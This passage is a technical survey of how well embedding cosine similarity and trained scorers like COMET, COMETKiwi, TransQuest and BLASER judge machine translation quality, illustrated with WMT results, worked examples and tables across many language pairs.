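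If a common vector compresses the cosines, dividing a margin by 1 − b, where b is the baseline similarity, undoes the compression. The baseline on Barančíková and Bojar's Czech data was 0.75 for E5 and 0.31 for LaBSE. With these baselines, the mean Greek margins become 0.0095/0.25 = 0.038 for E5 and 0.0277/0.69 = 0.040 for LaBSE, so the threefold difference between them almost disappears. Parupudi measured a baseline of 0.707 for E5, mostly on English text, which gives a margin of 0.032. He also measured a baseline of 0.051 for paraphrase-mpnet, an English relative of Multilingual MPNet. If the multilingual model has a similar baseline, its margin becomes 0.041.

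These estimates are rough because the baselines come from other texts and the formula assumes individual parts of equal length. But they suggest that, relative to each encoder's range, the planted errors moved E5's vectors nearly as far as the other encoders' vectors.

The narrow range has practical effects. E5's median margin was 0.0053, and if someone rounds the scores to two decimals, a gap of that size disappears nearly half the time. In the forum thread, E5's developers suggest stretching the scores:

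new score = 2 × (old score − 0.85) / (1.0 − 0.7)

This maps 0.7 to −1 and 1 to 1, so every difference between scores becomes 6.7 times as large. A fitted curve can make the scores even easier to interpret. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* reports that such curves reduced the average gap between human ratings and the scores of E5-base, a related English model, from 0.354 to less than 0.02 and barely changed the ranking of the sentence pairs.

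Looking only at the order of E5's scores, as Hugging Face advises, doesn't help here, because the Greek test measures that order and E5 had the lowest accuracy of the six scorers. Tense, pronouns and discourse connectives account for nearly half of its 344 wrong rankings, and its average margins in those categories were 0.0005, −0.0001 and −0.0009. Its vectors seem to contain almost no usable information about these errors, however the scores are scaled.

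### Errors that COMETKiwi misses

COMETKiwi beat all five encoders in nine of the 15 categories. Its lead was largest for pronouns, at 28 percentage points over the best encoder. It ranked 99.3% of the semantic-role items correctly, compared with 69.3% to 88.0% for the encoders.

COMETKiwi did worse than every encoder on numbers and dates. It ranked 72.0% of the date items correctly, while the weakest encoder reached 93.3%. Its average margin for dates was 0.0027, compared with 0.0673 over all items. Dates and numbers make up 12% of the test but 36% of its mistakes.

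This weakness also appears outside Greek. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) studied COMET, the related metric that also uses a reference, on translations between English and German. They drew many candidate translations from a system and used the metric to choose the one that agreed best with the others, so weaknesses in the metric showed up as errors in the chosen translations. They found that COMET was not sensitive enough to differences in numbers and names, and that further training on artificial examples didn't fully fix this. COMETKiwi did well on Greek names, at 98.7%, so only the weakness with numbers appears in both studies.

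Human ratings may be part of the cause. If wrong dates are rare in the rated translations, a model trained on those ratings has few chances to learn how serious they are. Cosine and COMETKiwi therefore miss partly different errors, and Kalogeros and colleagues plan to train a classifier on both scores. A user who cares mainly about dates and figures, such as in a timetable, might already do better with plain cosine.

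### Same source or different sources

Cosine similarity can reach 89% accuracy on Greek and still show correlations near zero on Czech, largely because the source sentence itself affects the cosine. This effect cancels when two translations of the same sentence are compared, but not in a correlation over many different sentences.

Suppose two systems translate two sentences:

| Source sentence | System | Cosine | Human score |
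|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.95 | 60 |
| A | 2 | 0.93 | 40 |
| B | 1 | 0.86 | 90 |
| B | 2 | 0.83 | 70 |

Cosine ranks the better translation higher for both sentences, so its accuracy on a test like the Greek one would be 100%. But the Pearson correlation over all four rows is −0.66, because sentence A has higher cosines and worse translations than sentence B.

DiIanni and Deutsch (2025) prove in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* that Pearson's correlation between two lists of scores equals the correlation between all the pairwise differences in those lists. When researchers evaluate a metric on 20 systems' translations of 1,000 source sentences, only about one pair of translations in a thousand shares a source. A correlation pooled over all the translations therefore reflects almost entirely comparisons between translations of different sentences.

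Their alternative takes only the differences between translations of the same source and computes one correlation over all of them. They compared the two measures on English–German data from WMT's 2024 campaign, which includes a deliberately limited scorer that is given only the source sentence.

| Scorer | Pooled correlation | Within-source correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the source | 0.262 | 0.000 |
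| Sees only the translation | 0.306 | 0.223 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.229 | 0.288 |

The source-only scorer gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so it can't rank them. It still has a higher pooled correlation than COMETKiwi, presumably because it has learned which sentences are hard to translate. In another experiment, DiIanni and Deutsch added a random amount to the human scores for each source sentence, the same for all its translations, and only the pooled correlation fell.

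LaBSE's Greek results give a rough idea of how much differences between source sentences could affect cosine. The mean margin of 0.0277 and accuracy of 87.73% imply that the margins have a standard deviation of about 0.024, if they are normally distributed. If we assume that the part of the cosine that depends on the source sentence has a standard deviation of 0.05, a correct translation of one sentence scores higher than a flawed translation of another only about 64% of the time. This is a drop of 24 percentage points with the same encoder and the same errors.

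Differences between source sentences can't fully explain LaBSE's low correlations on the Czech data, which were 0.03 and 0.06. In this example, if half of the translations were flawed, the cosine would still have a correlation of about 0.25 with correctness. Lowering that to 0.05 would require a standard deviation of about 0.28, which is implausible for cosines that average 0.88 and can't exceed 1.

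The Greek test also compares translations with almost the same wording, since the incorrect one is a copy of the correct one with a single alteration. Real systems choose different words and sentence structures, which changes the cosine even when both translations are good. A good translation may have a lower cosine than a bad one if it is freer.

### Higher scores for word-by-word translations

Zhao, Glavaš and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Limitations of Cross-lingual Encoders as Exposed by Reference-Free Machine Translation* that cosine tends to favour literal translations. They tested LASER, the older encoder trained on translations, on WMT 2017 translations into English from seven languages. Its cosines had an average correlation of 41.1 with human scores for single segments, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Two metrics that use a reference translation correlated better, with sentence-level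 BLEU at 48.1 and chrF++, which also counts shared character sequences, at 57.9.

A correlation of 41.1 is far better than the results on Czech. But these translations are into English and come from older systems, and LaBSE also did much better on pairs translated into English in the data from Fomicheva and colleagues.

To find out why LASER did not do better, Zhao and colleagues compared its cosines for human translations and for altered versions. One of their German sentences is "Putin teilte aus und beschuldigte Ankara, Russland in den Rücken gefallen zu sein." They list these English versions:

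| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Human reference | "Mr Putin lashed out, accusing Ankara of stabbing Moscow in the back." |
| Reference in German word order | "Mr Putin lashed out, accusing Ankara of Moscow in the back stabbing." |
| Word by word, by an expert | "Putin lashed out and accused Ankara, Russia in the back fallen to be." |
| Word by word, by Google Translate | "Putin divided out and accused Ankara Russia in the move like to his." |

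Across 50 German sentences, LASER gave the human references higher cosines than randomly shuffled versions, so it is somewhat sensitive to word order. But it scored the references about the same as versions in German word order, which read badly in English, and clearly lower than the expert's word-by-word translations. Those translations stay closer to the source than the references do, since a human translator might turn "Russland" into "Moscow" and add a "Mr". The literal version of Yamada's rice-pot idiom also had the higher cosine.

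Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison on more sentences by looking up each word separately in Google Translate. These translations are much worse than the expert's because it often picks the wrong sense of a word, such as "his" for the German verb "sein" ("to be"). LASER still gave them a higher cosine similarity than the human reference in 70.2% of cases for Czech, 65.7% for German and 53.9% for Finnish.

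The planted-error test can't detect an encoder's bias toward literal translations, because the test's correct and incorrect translations are equally literal. An encoder could rank every Greek item correctly and still score a clumsy word-by-word translation above a natural one.

Zhao and colleagues tried two ways to better align the two languages' vectors. The first learns a rotation that brings one language's vectors as close as possible to those of their translations. The second takes the differences between the vectors of matching sentences, finds the direction they have most in common, and removes it from every vector. LASER's average correlation was 41.1 without either method, 41.1 with the rotation and 40.8 with the second method. Neither method made much difference to how often literal translations won. For Czech, they still won 70.7% of the time with the rotation and 67.5% with the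 second method.

Realignment helped multilingual BERT more than LASER. The BERT metric, which matches individual tokens instead of comparing sentence vectors, rose from 34.0 to 45.0, partly because the best version matched pairs of neighbouring words. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to LASER's training on translations, which had already aligned its languages fairly well.

LASER improved when Zhao and colleagues added an English language model's score to the similarity, with a weight of 0.1. Such a model gives unnatural sentences a low probability, whatever the source. The best version, which also used the second realignment method, reached a correlation of 55.2, above sentence-level BLEU but still below chrF++. For Czech, it scored word-by-word translations above the human reference in only 7.0% of cases.

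They list no result for the language model on its own, so it's unclear how much the cosine contributes to the 55.2. DiIanni and Deutsch's scorer that uses only the translation had a within-source correlation of 0.223, which suggests that a good deal of quality can be judged without the source. But such a scorer would give a high score to a fluent sentence unrelated to the source, so it still needs some measure of meaning.

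WMT's 2018 segment-level test compared only differently worded translations of the same source. LASER's average Kendall's tau was 0.150, which means cosine agreed with the human judges on about 57.5% of the pairs. By comparison, LaBSE ranked 88% of the pairs correctly on the planted Greek errors. Sentence-level BLEU agreed with the judges on about 62% of the WMT pairs, and the best versions with a language model on about 64%.

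Averaging over many sentences doesn't always help either. Systems in the same campaign translate the same sentences, so differences between source sentences largely cancel in their average scores. LASER's cosines had an average correlation with human scores for whole systems of 0.800 in 2017 and 0.139 in 2019, compared with 0.933 and 0.907 for BLEU. In 2019, the correlation was −0.745 for Gujarati, which LASER doesn't cover, −0.611 for Kazakh and −0.303 for Russian, so worse systems tended to have higher cosines for these languages. The language model raised the Russian correlation to about 0.6 but lowered the Kazakh one to between −0.74 and −0.90.

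## Independent encoding, joint encoding and trained scorers

Zhao and colleagues added a language model's score to LASER's cosine similarity, and the combined score agreed better with human judgements than the cosine alone. They did not change LASER itself, so part of the weakness of cosine scoring lies outside the encoder. Cosine scoring combines three design choices: the encoder reads each sentence alone, pooling reduces each sentence to one vector, and a fixed formula, not fitted to human judgements, turns the two vectors into a score. Other scorers change one or more of these choices.

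| Scorer | What the encoder reads | How the score arises | Fitted to human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with LaBSE or E5 | Each sentence alone | Cosine of two sentence vectors | No |
| BERTScore | Each sentence alone | Cosines between token vectors | No |
| SiameseTransQuest | Each sentence alone | Cosine of two sentence vectors | Yes |
| COMET | Each sentence alone | Trained network on the sentence vectors | Yes |
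| COMETKiwi, MonoTransQuest | Source and translation together | Trained output layers on one vector for the pair | Yes |
| Language model as judge | Source and translation together | The model writes a score | Usually not |

### What each step loses

An encoder that reads only the source must produce a vector that holds every detail a translation might get wrong. For example, the source vector must clearly record that the bars are metal rods to reveal the error in the Chinese translation that turned rusted bars into a rusted pub. Nothing in the encoder's input marks that detail as more important than the cage or the waking up.

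Pooling then dilutes the wrong word. Suppose one of a translation's n tokens is wrong, and its own part is unrelated to that of the correct token. In Mitra and Kumar's model of pooling, the cosine between the pooled vectors of the correct and the flawed translation then falls short of 1 by

ρ / (n(n + ρ))

When ρ = 1, meaning a token's own part is as long as the part all tokens share, the drop is 0.0091 for 10 tokens, 0.0024 for 20 and 0.0006 for 40. Doubling the sentence length cuts the drop to about a quarter. Real encoders can show a larger drop, because a wrong word also changes the vectors of the words around it. Some errors still barely change the similarity, as the pronouns in the Greek test showed.

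The cosine formula is symmetric, so swapping the source and translation vectors leaves the score unchanged. Suppose an encoder gives sentences with the same meaning the same vector in every language. One sentence states that a clinic closes on Mondays and public holidays, and another states only that it closes on Mondays. The translation omits the holidays if the longer sentence is the source and invents them if the shorter one is, but the cosine is the same in both cases.

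Both errors usually lowered the cosine in the Greek test, so symmetry doesn't stop an encoder from detecting them. But the score can't show which error occurred, so it can't penalise an invented statement more than a missing one. A system that returns the source sentence untranslated also gets a cosine of exactly 1, the highest possible score.

Cosine also gives every coordinate the same weight. Suppose the first coordinate records a sentence's subject matter, the second its tense and the third its punctuation. The source is (10, 1, 1), a good translation with different punctuation is (10, 1, −1), and a translation in the wrong tense is (10, −1, 1). Both translations have a cosine of 100/102, or about 0.98, with the source. If we weight the coordinate products by 1, 5 and 0 before adding them, the good translation scores 105 and the bad one 95. We can fit such weights to human ratings.

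### Cosine and the information in a vector

Real coordinates rarely have such clear meanings. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, examined whether cosine similarity reflects the linguistic information in the vectors. They used four models, including multilingual BERT and a smaller version of XLM-R, which they call RoBERTa. From each model they took three vectors per sentence: the average of its token vectors, the vector of the special first token, and the vector of one random token. They then trained a simple classifier on each kind of vector for 216 tasks in grammar, meaning, discourse and reasoning.

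In Electra, a relative of BERT trained to spot replaced words, the special token's vector was almost at a right angle to the average vector, but the two gave similar results on the tasks about word forms, syntax and meaning. The random token's vector was very close to the average vector but did much worse on those tasks. In XLM-R, all three vectors were close together, yet their results differed widely. Cosine similarity therefore didn't predict which vectors would perform similarly.

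Nastase and Merlo also trained a network to recognise a sentence's phrase structure from one kind of vector and tested it on the others. For BERT and Electra it worked about as well on those, so the vectors seem to hold this information in the same form even though they point in different directions. Nastase and Merlo conclude that linguistic features lie in weighted combinations of coordinates, which cosine ignores.

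This applies only partly to translation scoring, which compares the same kind of vector for two different sentences. A separate common vector for each kind of embedding could put embeddings of different kinds at right angles without changing what they record about the sentence. Nastase and Merlo also left out encoders trained for similarity, such as LaBSE and E5. Still, their result is consistent with the gain that Nonomura and colleagues got by training a single layer on frozen XLM-R vectors.

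### COMET's trained network

Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, kept separate encoding and pooling but replaced the cosine with a trained network. XLM-R reads the source, the translation and a human reference one at a time. For each token, COMET takes a weighted mix of the vectors from all the layers, with weights learned in training, and then averages over the tokens. This gives three sentence vectors, s for the source, h for the translation and r for the reference. COMET joins six vectors into one long list:

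[ h ; r ; h ⊙ s ; h ⊙ r ; |h − s| ; |h − r| ]

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and the vertical bars take the absolute value of each difference. A small feed-forward network turns this list into a score. Training minimises the squared difference between that score and the human score, and adjusts the encoder as well as the network.

*COMET-poly* (Züfle, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) describes the version without a reference, which uses both sentence vectors, their absolute difference and their elementwise product. For a source (2, 1) and a translation (2, −1), the network receives (2, 1), (2, −1), (0, 2) and (4, −1). The last pair adds up to the dot product, 3, and the dot product equals the cosine when both vectors have length 1. The network could learn to compute the cosine, but it could also give more weight to the second coordinate, where the two vectors differ.

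Like the cosine, the absolute difference and the product do not change when source and translation swap places, so only the raw vectors let the network distinguish an omission from an addition. COMET leaves out the raw source vector because adding it improved agreement with human judges in only 8 of 18 language pairs, with an average gain of 0.0009 in Kendall's tau across those 8. It still uses the raw vectors of the translation and the reference.

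Rei and colleagues also trained a version without any scoring network. It learns from pairs of translations of the same source, where judges preferred h⁺ to h⁻. For the source, the loss is

max(0, d(s, h⁺) − d(s, h⁻) + ε)

where d is the straight-line distance between two vectors and ε is a margin. The loss is zero once the better translation is closer to the source than the worse one by at least ε. A second term does the same for the reference. LaBSE's basic training lacks this comparison.

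This ranking version beat both network versions in seven of eight language pairs out of English. For English–Czech its Kendall's tau was 0.603, compared with 0.537 and 0.524 for the network versions, 0.500 for BERTScore and 0.364 for BLEU. The ranking version had an advantage because it was the only one trained on WMT's ranked pairs, the same kind of data as the test. Still, the results show that a plain, symmetric distance between separately encoded sentences can work well if the encoder has been trained on human judgements and a reference is available.

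### COMETKiwi's joint encoding

COMETKiwi shares COMET's name and much of its training method, but it encodes the source and translation jointly. *CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) describes joining the two sentences into one sequence and passing it through the encoder. Attention in every layer can then carry information between any two tokens, including tokens from different sentences. The vector for the Chinese word for "pub" can therefore draw on "rusted" and "bars" and reflect that the word doesn't fit.

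COMETKiwi then mixes the layers with learned weights, some of which can be zero, and passes the special first token's vector to a two-layer network that produces the score. The score still comes from one vector, but that vector describes the pair of sentences, after the model has compared their words. A variant of the model also uses the vectors of the translation's individual tokens to label each word as good or bad, whereas a cosine between two pooled vectors can't locate an error.

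Joint encoding alone is not enough to judge translation quality. Bao, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *Alibaba-Translate China's Submission for WMT 2022 Quality Estimation Shared Task*, trained a similar joint model called UniTE in stages. The first stage used machine translations that they had damaged by deleting words, scored by earlier versions of UniTE. The table gives Spearman correlations with human scores, multiplied by 100. COMET-QE, the version of COMET that needs no reference translation, encodes the sentences separately and had already been trained on human ratings.

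| Model | All pairs together | English–German | English–Russian | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-QE, separate encoding | 39.8 | 49.4 | 46.5 | 23.5 |
| UniTE, artificial data only | 28.5 | 41.5 | 22.2 | 20.4 |
| UniTE, after human direct assessments | 44.5 | 49.3 | 50.3 | 25.2 |

Before training on human ratings, the joint-encoding model did worse than the independent-encoding model in every column. After that training, it did better in three columns and about equally well in the fourth. The two models learned from different data, so the table doesn't measure the value of joint encoding.

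### The cost of separate encoding

*TransQuest* (Ranasinghe, Orăsan and Mitkov, 2020) gives a cleaner comparison, using two scorers built on the large version of XLM-R. MonoTransQuest reads source and translation together and predicts the score from the special first token. SiameseTransQuest encodes them separately, averages the token vectors of each and takes the cosine of the two averages. For each language pair, both scorers were trained on the same 7,000 human-scored translations, with the whole encoder adjusted to reduce the squared error.

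The table gives Pearson correlations with human direct assessments on 1,000 test translations per language pair. The correlations for untrained cosine come from Nonomura and colleagues, who tested XLM-R on translations from the same collection, though not necessarily the same 1,000.

| Language pair | XLM-R cosine, no human scores | Separate encoding, trained cosine | Joint encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
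| English–German | −0.071 | 0.399 | 0.467 |
| English–Chinese | −0.022 | 0.407 | 0.478 |
| Romanian–English | 0.347 | 0.850 | 0.898 |
| Estonian–English | 0.032 | 0.680 | 0.775 |
| Nepali–English | 0.059 | 0.708 | 0.791 |
| Sinhala–English | 0.201 | 0.596 | 0.653 |
| Russian–English | – | 0.713 | 0.773 |

Separate encoding with a trained cosine gives correlations 0.05 to 0.09 lower than joint encoding, with an average gap of 0.07. This gap combines the effects of separate encoding, pooling and the cosine formula, because SiameseTransQuest keeps all three. On the six language pairs that also have an untrained result, training on human scores raised the average correlation from about 0.09 to 0.61, and joint encoding raised it to 0.68. Most of the improvement therefore came from the human scores. LaBSE is a much better starting point than XLM-R, averaging 0.396 on these six pairs without training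 on human scores.

Joint encoding had a smaller advantage when the scorers predicted how much editing a translation needed, leading by 0.01 to 0.04 across eight data sets. The Czech scorers of Barančíková and Bojar also suggest a small gap, since the one built on separate XLM-R vectors came within 0.04 of COMETKiwi in both years.

These correlations probably overstate how well either design would do in new conditions. For each language pair, the test translations came from the same kind of text and the same translation system as the training data. Because the correlations are pooled, a scorer can also raise them by learning which sentences are hard to translate. Züfle and colleagues trained a reference-free COMET on 600,000 direct assessments from earlier years and tested it on WMT's 2024 translations. Its average correlation with human scores was only 0.105, or 0.245 with a reference.

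The reference-free correlation rose to 0.160 when the scorer was given a second system's translation of the same sentence, chosen because its embedding was closest to that of the translation under evaluation. This requires no human work, but it can only be used when several translations exist. When the scorer also received the human score of that second translation, the correlation reached 0.267.

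A trained scorer needs rated translations, but not necessarily many for each language. Ranasinghe and colleagues trained a joint model on translations from Estonian, Romanian and Russian into English, then trained it further on only 100 rated translations from Nepali. It reached 0.742 on Nepali, compared with 0.124 for a model trained on those 100 alone and 0.791 for one trained on all 7,000.

Separate encoding is faster than joint encoding. On the same graphics card, SiameseTransQuest, which encodes the two sentences separately, scored 1,000 pairs in 16 seconds, while MonoTransQuest, which encodes them together, took 35. One reason is that attention compares all the tokens in a pass with each other. For two sentences of 25 tokens each, a joint pass makes 50 × 50 = 2,500 comparisons in each layer, while two separate passes make 2 × 25 × 25 = 1,250.

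The speed gap becomes much wider when a program searches for translations. Matching 1,000 sources against 1,000 candidates takes 2,000 encodings, about 16 seconds at SiameseTransQuest's speed, plus a million quick cosine calculations. Joint encoding would have to process all million pairs, which would take nearly ten hours at MonoTransQuest's speed. When each source sentence has only one finished translation to score, the difference is a fraction of a second per sentence.

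### The strongest evaluators in 2025

COMETKiwi led WMT's quality estimation task in 2022, and a larger version ranked first in every 2023 task, as Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling up COMETKIWI*. In 2025, the original COMETKiwi was among the weaker scorers. The table shows results from Lavie and colleagues, averaged over 14 language pairs with references. The system-level figure measures how closely a scorer's results match human judgments about which of two systems is better. The segment-level figure is the share of pairs of translations of the same source for which the scorer's result matches the human judge's, whether that is a win for one translation or a tie.

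| Scorer | Uses a reference | Trained on human scores | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | No | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref, built on OpenAI's o3 | Yes | No | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| YiSi-1 | Yes | No | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Yes | No | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | Yes | No | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Scorer that sees only the translation | No | Yes | 0.572 | 0.494 |
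| COMETKiwi | No | Yes | 0.526 | 0.484 |

The source-only scorer rates all translations of a sentence alike, so its segment-level agreement of 0.193 is roughly the share of ties in the human scores. Given that share, ordering every pair at random would give an agreement of about 0.40. COMETKiwi scored above this random baseline but below a scorer that doesn't use the source.

YiSi-1 and BERTScore encode sentences separately, compare vectors by cosine and are not trained on human ratings, yet they were among the best metrics for scoring segments. Unlike plain cosine scoring, they match individual tokens instead of pooling them into one vector, and they compare the translation with a reference in the same language. The reference seems to matter more, since chrF, which only counts shared character sequences, did equally well. Reference quality also matters, as the system-level scores of these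 three metrics were 0.15 to 0.16 lower in language pairs with poor references than in those with good ones.

Part of COMETKiwi's decline may come from some developers tuning translation systems to score well on automatic metrics, which makes those metrics less reliable measures of translation quality. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems likely to have been tuned this way, COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770 at the system level and COMETKiwi from 0.526 to 0.551. The test texts were also longer and deliberately difficult, and they covered more languages than in earlier years.

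Some of the worst 2025 translations were in the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Serbian in Latin letters where the task required Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each scorer could pick out translations that a human judge had scored below 10 out of 100. For Serbian, a second human judge reached an F1 score of 86%, GPT-4.1 74%, COMETKiwi 55% and chrF 17%. Plain cosine similarity with an encoder such as LaBSE would probably struggle to detect these errors, because the encoder's training rewards similar vectors for the same meaning in different languages.

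### Entries for 2026

For 2026, WMT added a task in which systems directly identify error-free segments that can be used without human review. Two teams described their entries before the organisers had released the human scores, so neither paper reports how well its system agreed with those scores.

Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, used GPT-5.4 as a judge with reasoning switched off and asked it only for a score, not a list of errors. They compared prompts by AUC on translations from earlier years and dropped those that did no better than COMETKiwi and the larger related model xCOMET. Among prompts with similar AUC, they chose one whose accuracy changed little when they moved the threshold for calling a segment error-free. Scorers with nearly the same AUC can differ greatly in how sensitive their accuracy is to the threshold, which matters to anyone who has to set one before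 seeing the human scores.

Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, instead give a language model a different text for each kind of error. To check accuracy, the model reads the source and the translation together and marks omissions in the source, where the missing words are. To check fluency, it reads only the translation. In a third check, it reads the whole translated document for names and terms that change between passages. This third check altered about a tenth of the segment scores but hardly affected the ranking of the systems.

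Among about 30 entries, machine translations corrected by people had an average FACET rank of 1.3, while human translations written from scratch averaged only 13.3. Kim and colleagues suggest that FACET may reward polished text or penalise the freer choices of human translators. If the second explanation is right, a scorer that processes both sentences together would share LASER's bias towards translations that stay close to the source.

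## Embedding similarity across many languages and in summarisation

Trained scorers learn from human ratings, which don't exist for most languages. Lavie and colleagues list poor agreement with human judges on low-resource languages, which have little text or translation data, as one of the main weaknesses of current scorers. Cosine similarity needs only an encoder that covers the language, so it may be most useful where trained scorers are weakest.

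### Cosine and trained scorers in 144 translation directions

The broadest test is in *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Meta project to translate some 1,600 languages. They built Met-BOUQuET, a collection of human ratings of machine translations in 161 directions, 73% of which don't involve English. Raters used an extension of XSTS, a scale from 1 (very little shared meaning) to 5 (meaning and style fully preserved).

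Alastruey and colleagues computed the Spearman correlation between each scorer's output and the human ratings separately for each of 144 translation directions, then averaged the results, so differences between languages can't inflate the figures. Two of the scorers are plain cosine similarities, one using Meta's sentence encoder SONAR, which covers about 200 languages, and the other using Meta's OmniSONAR, which covers about 1,600. MetricX is a trained scorer from Google.

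| Scorer | Source only | Reference only |
|---|---|---|
| SONAR cosine | 0.359 | 0.485 |
| OmniSONAR cosine | 0.431 | 0.465 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.349 | – |
| xCOMET | 0.316 | 0.466 |
| MetricX | 0.370 | 0.453 |
| BLASER 3 | 0.474 | 0.483 |
| chrF++ | – | 0.414 |

Without a reference, OmniSONAR's cosine agreed with the judges better than three scorers trained on human ratings did. Its correlation was far higher than the near-zero ones on English–Czech, probably in part because the translations varied widely in quality. About 30% of the ratings were very low and another 30% very high, partly because the researchers chose systems to produce varied errors. It probably also helped that the judges mainly rated how much meaning survived, which is what the encoders learn to represent.

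Cosine does worse on data without these features. *BLASER 2.0* (Dale and Costa-jussà, 2024) tested cosine similarity between SONAR embeddings on WMT's 2023 quality estimation data, excluding hallucinations. The ratings in this data also count fluency. Cosine's correlation with the ratings averaged 0.28 over eight translation directions, compared with 0.49 for COMETKiwi. For English–German, the correlations were 0.17 and 0.41.

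### BLASER, a small trained scorer on sentence vectors

Like the reference-free version of COMET, BLASER 3 gives a trained network both sentence vectors, their absolute difference and their elementwise product. The vectors come from OmniSONAR, which stays frozen, and have 1,024 numbers each. The network reduces the combined 4,096 numbers to 256, and a final layer turns those into a score. Each rating protocol has its own final layer, so the network can learn from direct assessments, MQM and XSTS together even though their scales differ.

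The 1.6 million human ratings cover 204 directions, which is few for a system meant to serve 1,600 languages, so Alastruey and colleagues added 10 million artificial examples. They had five models translate 2 million sentences that already had reference translations, then scored the results with the version of MetricX that uses a reference. BLASER 3 learned to predict those scores from the source and translation alone. On 77 directions, it reached a correlation of 0.55, or 0.53 without the artificial examples, while MetricX reached 0.47. Training took 90 minutes on one graphics card because it changed only about 9 million parameters.

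The trained formula improved only modestly on cosine on Met-BOUQuET, from 0.431 to 0.474, so most of the agreement with the judges came from the vectors. The gain was larger on the WMT data, where the earlier BLASER 2.0 reached 0.37 and cosine reached 0.28 using the same SONAR vectors. A trained formula seems to matter more when the judges consider things other than meaning.

BLASER 3 also had an advantage in this comparison because part of its training data came from the development portion of Met-BOUQuET, which used the same rating protocol. MetricX and xCOMET had not been trained on ratings from that protocol. Dale and Costa-jussà warn that a SONAR-based scorer may also favour translation systems built on SONAR, because both can share the encoder's blind spots.

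BLASER 3's advantage depended on the direction of translation. Its correlation was 0.65 for translations into English and 0.46 for translations out of English, where MetricX scored 0.47. Alastruey and colleagues suggest that OmniSONAR transfers well to new source languages because sources are proper sentences, whereas machine translations contain errors that distort the vectors.

### Translations into the wrong language

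When a translation system handles the target language poorly, it often produces output in a related language it handles better. The result is usually useless to the reader, but cosine similarity doesn't reliably detect the error because multilingual encoders learn embeddings that depend little on a sentence's language. Alastruey and colleagues found that automatic metrics often miss such errors even when given a reference translation in the right language.

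To fix this, they use GlotLID, a program that identifies languages, and multiply each score by its confidence that the translation is in the requested language. Suppose a translation into the wrong language has a cosine of 0.90 and a mediocre translation into the right language has 0.70. If GlotLID's confidence is 0.02 for the first and 0.95 for the second, the scores become 0.018 and 0.665, and the translation into the right language ranks higher.

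The adjustment raised the figures for every source-only scorer in the comparison. SONAR's cosine rose from 0.359 to 0.429, OmniSONAR's from 0.431 to 0.486, MetricX from 0.370 to 0.419 and BLASER 3 from 0.474 to 0.523. With a reference, the effect was mixed, and SONAR's cosine fell from 0.485 to 0.471.

Alastruey and colleagues note that when a quality score is multiplied by language-identification confidence, 0 on the original scale must mean the worst quality. Encoders that give unrelated sentences a high cosine don't meet this condition. Multilingual E5, for example, gives unrelated English and Czech sentences a cosine of about 0.75. If GlotLID is 95% confident that an unrelated sentence is Czech, that sentence scores 0.71. A good translation with a cosine of 0.92 but a confidence of 0.75 scores only 0.69. Subtracting the baseline of 0.75 from each cosine and dividing by 0.25 before multiplying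 changes the scores to 0 and 0.51, which ranks the good translation first. Score compression doesn't affect a ranking by cosine alone, but it can change the ranking when the cosine is multiplied by another score.

GlotLID also doesn't work in every case. English to Egyptian Arabic was among the translation directions with the lowest correlations, partly because judges marked down translations into Modern Standard Arabic but no automatic scorer did.

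The next table groups the directions by resources. "High" languages have at least 50 million sentence pairs for training, and "low" covers all others.

| Scorer | High to high | Low to high | High to low | Low to low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONAR cosine | 0.566 | 0.533 | 0.443 | 0.446 |
| OmniSONAR cosine | 0.576 | 0.544 | 0.435 | 0.453 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.541 | 0.353 | 0.395 | 0.325 |
| xCOMET | 0.601 | 0.559 | 0.447 | 0.385 |
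| MetricX | 0.599 | 0.549 | 0.466 | 0.435 |
| BLASER 3 | 0.619 | 0.575 | 0.470 | 0.489 |

Each figure is a scorer's best result in that group, with or without a reference and with or without the language adjustment, so all are somewhat optimistic. Between well-resourced languages, MetricX and xCOMET beat plain cosine by about 0.02. Between two low-resource languages, OmniSONAR's cosine beat MetricX by about 0.02 and xCOMET by 0.07. The language adjustment mattered most for translations from high- to low-resource languages, where the best source-only score rose from 0.320 to 0.470.

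Alastruey and colleagues read translations between Swedish and English and between Italian and Romanian. They found that the automatic scores usually agreed with the judges on obvious hallucinations and reversed meanings, but were too high when a single key word was wrong. In one example, a Swedish sentence says that a cucumber grew bigger, but the English translation says "tomato". Literal translations also tended to score higher, as they did with LASER's cosine.

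### Indian languages and Luxembourgish

*Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 scorers in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Gujarati, Tamil and Telugu. Two native speakers per language rated 2,604 machine translations from English and 2,571 machine summaries of BBC news articles on five-point scales. The researchers label only MetricX-24 and one other scorer as reference-free, so LaBSE's cosine similarity here compares the output with a human reference. The table gives Pearson correlations between the scores and these ratings. Faithfulness means that a summary does not invent or contradict facts.

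| Scorer | Translation adequacy | Translation fluency | Summary faithfulness | Summary coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE cosine | 0.286 | 0.346 | 0.132 | 0.172 |
| COMET | 0.267 | 0.339 | 0.214 | 0.251 |
| MetricX-24 | 0.311 | 0.375 | – | – |
| BERTScore | 0.244 | 0.310 | 0.208 | 0.251 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.210 | 0.276 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.189 | 0.246 | 0.258 | 0.279 |
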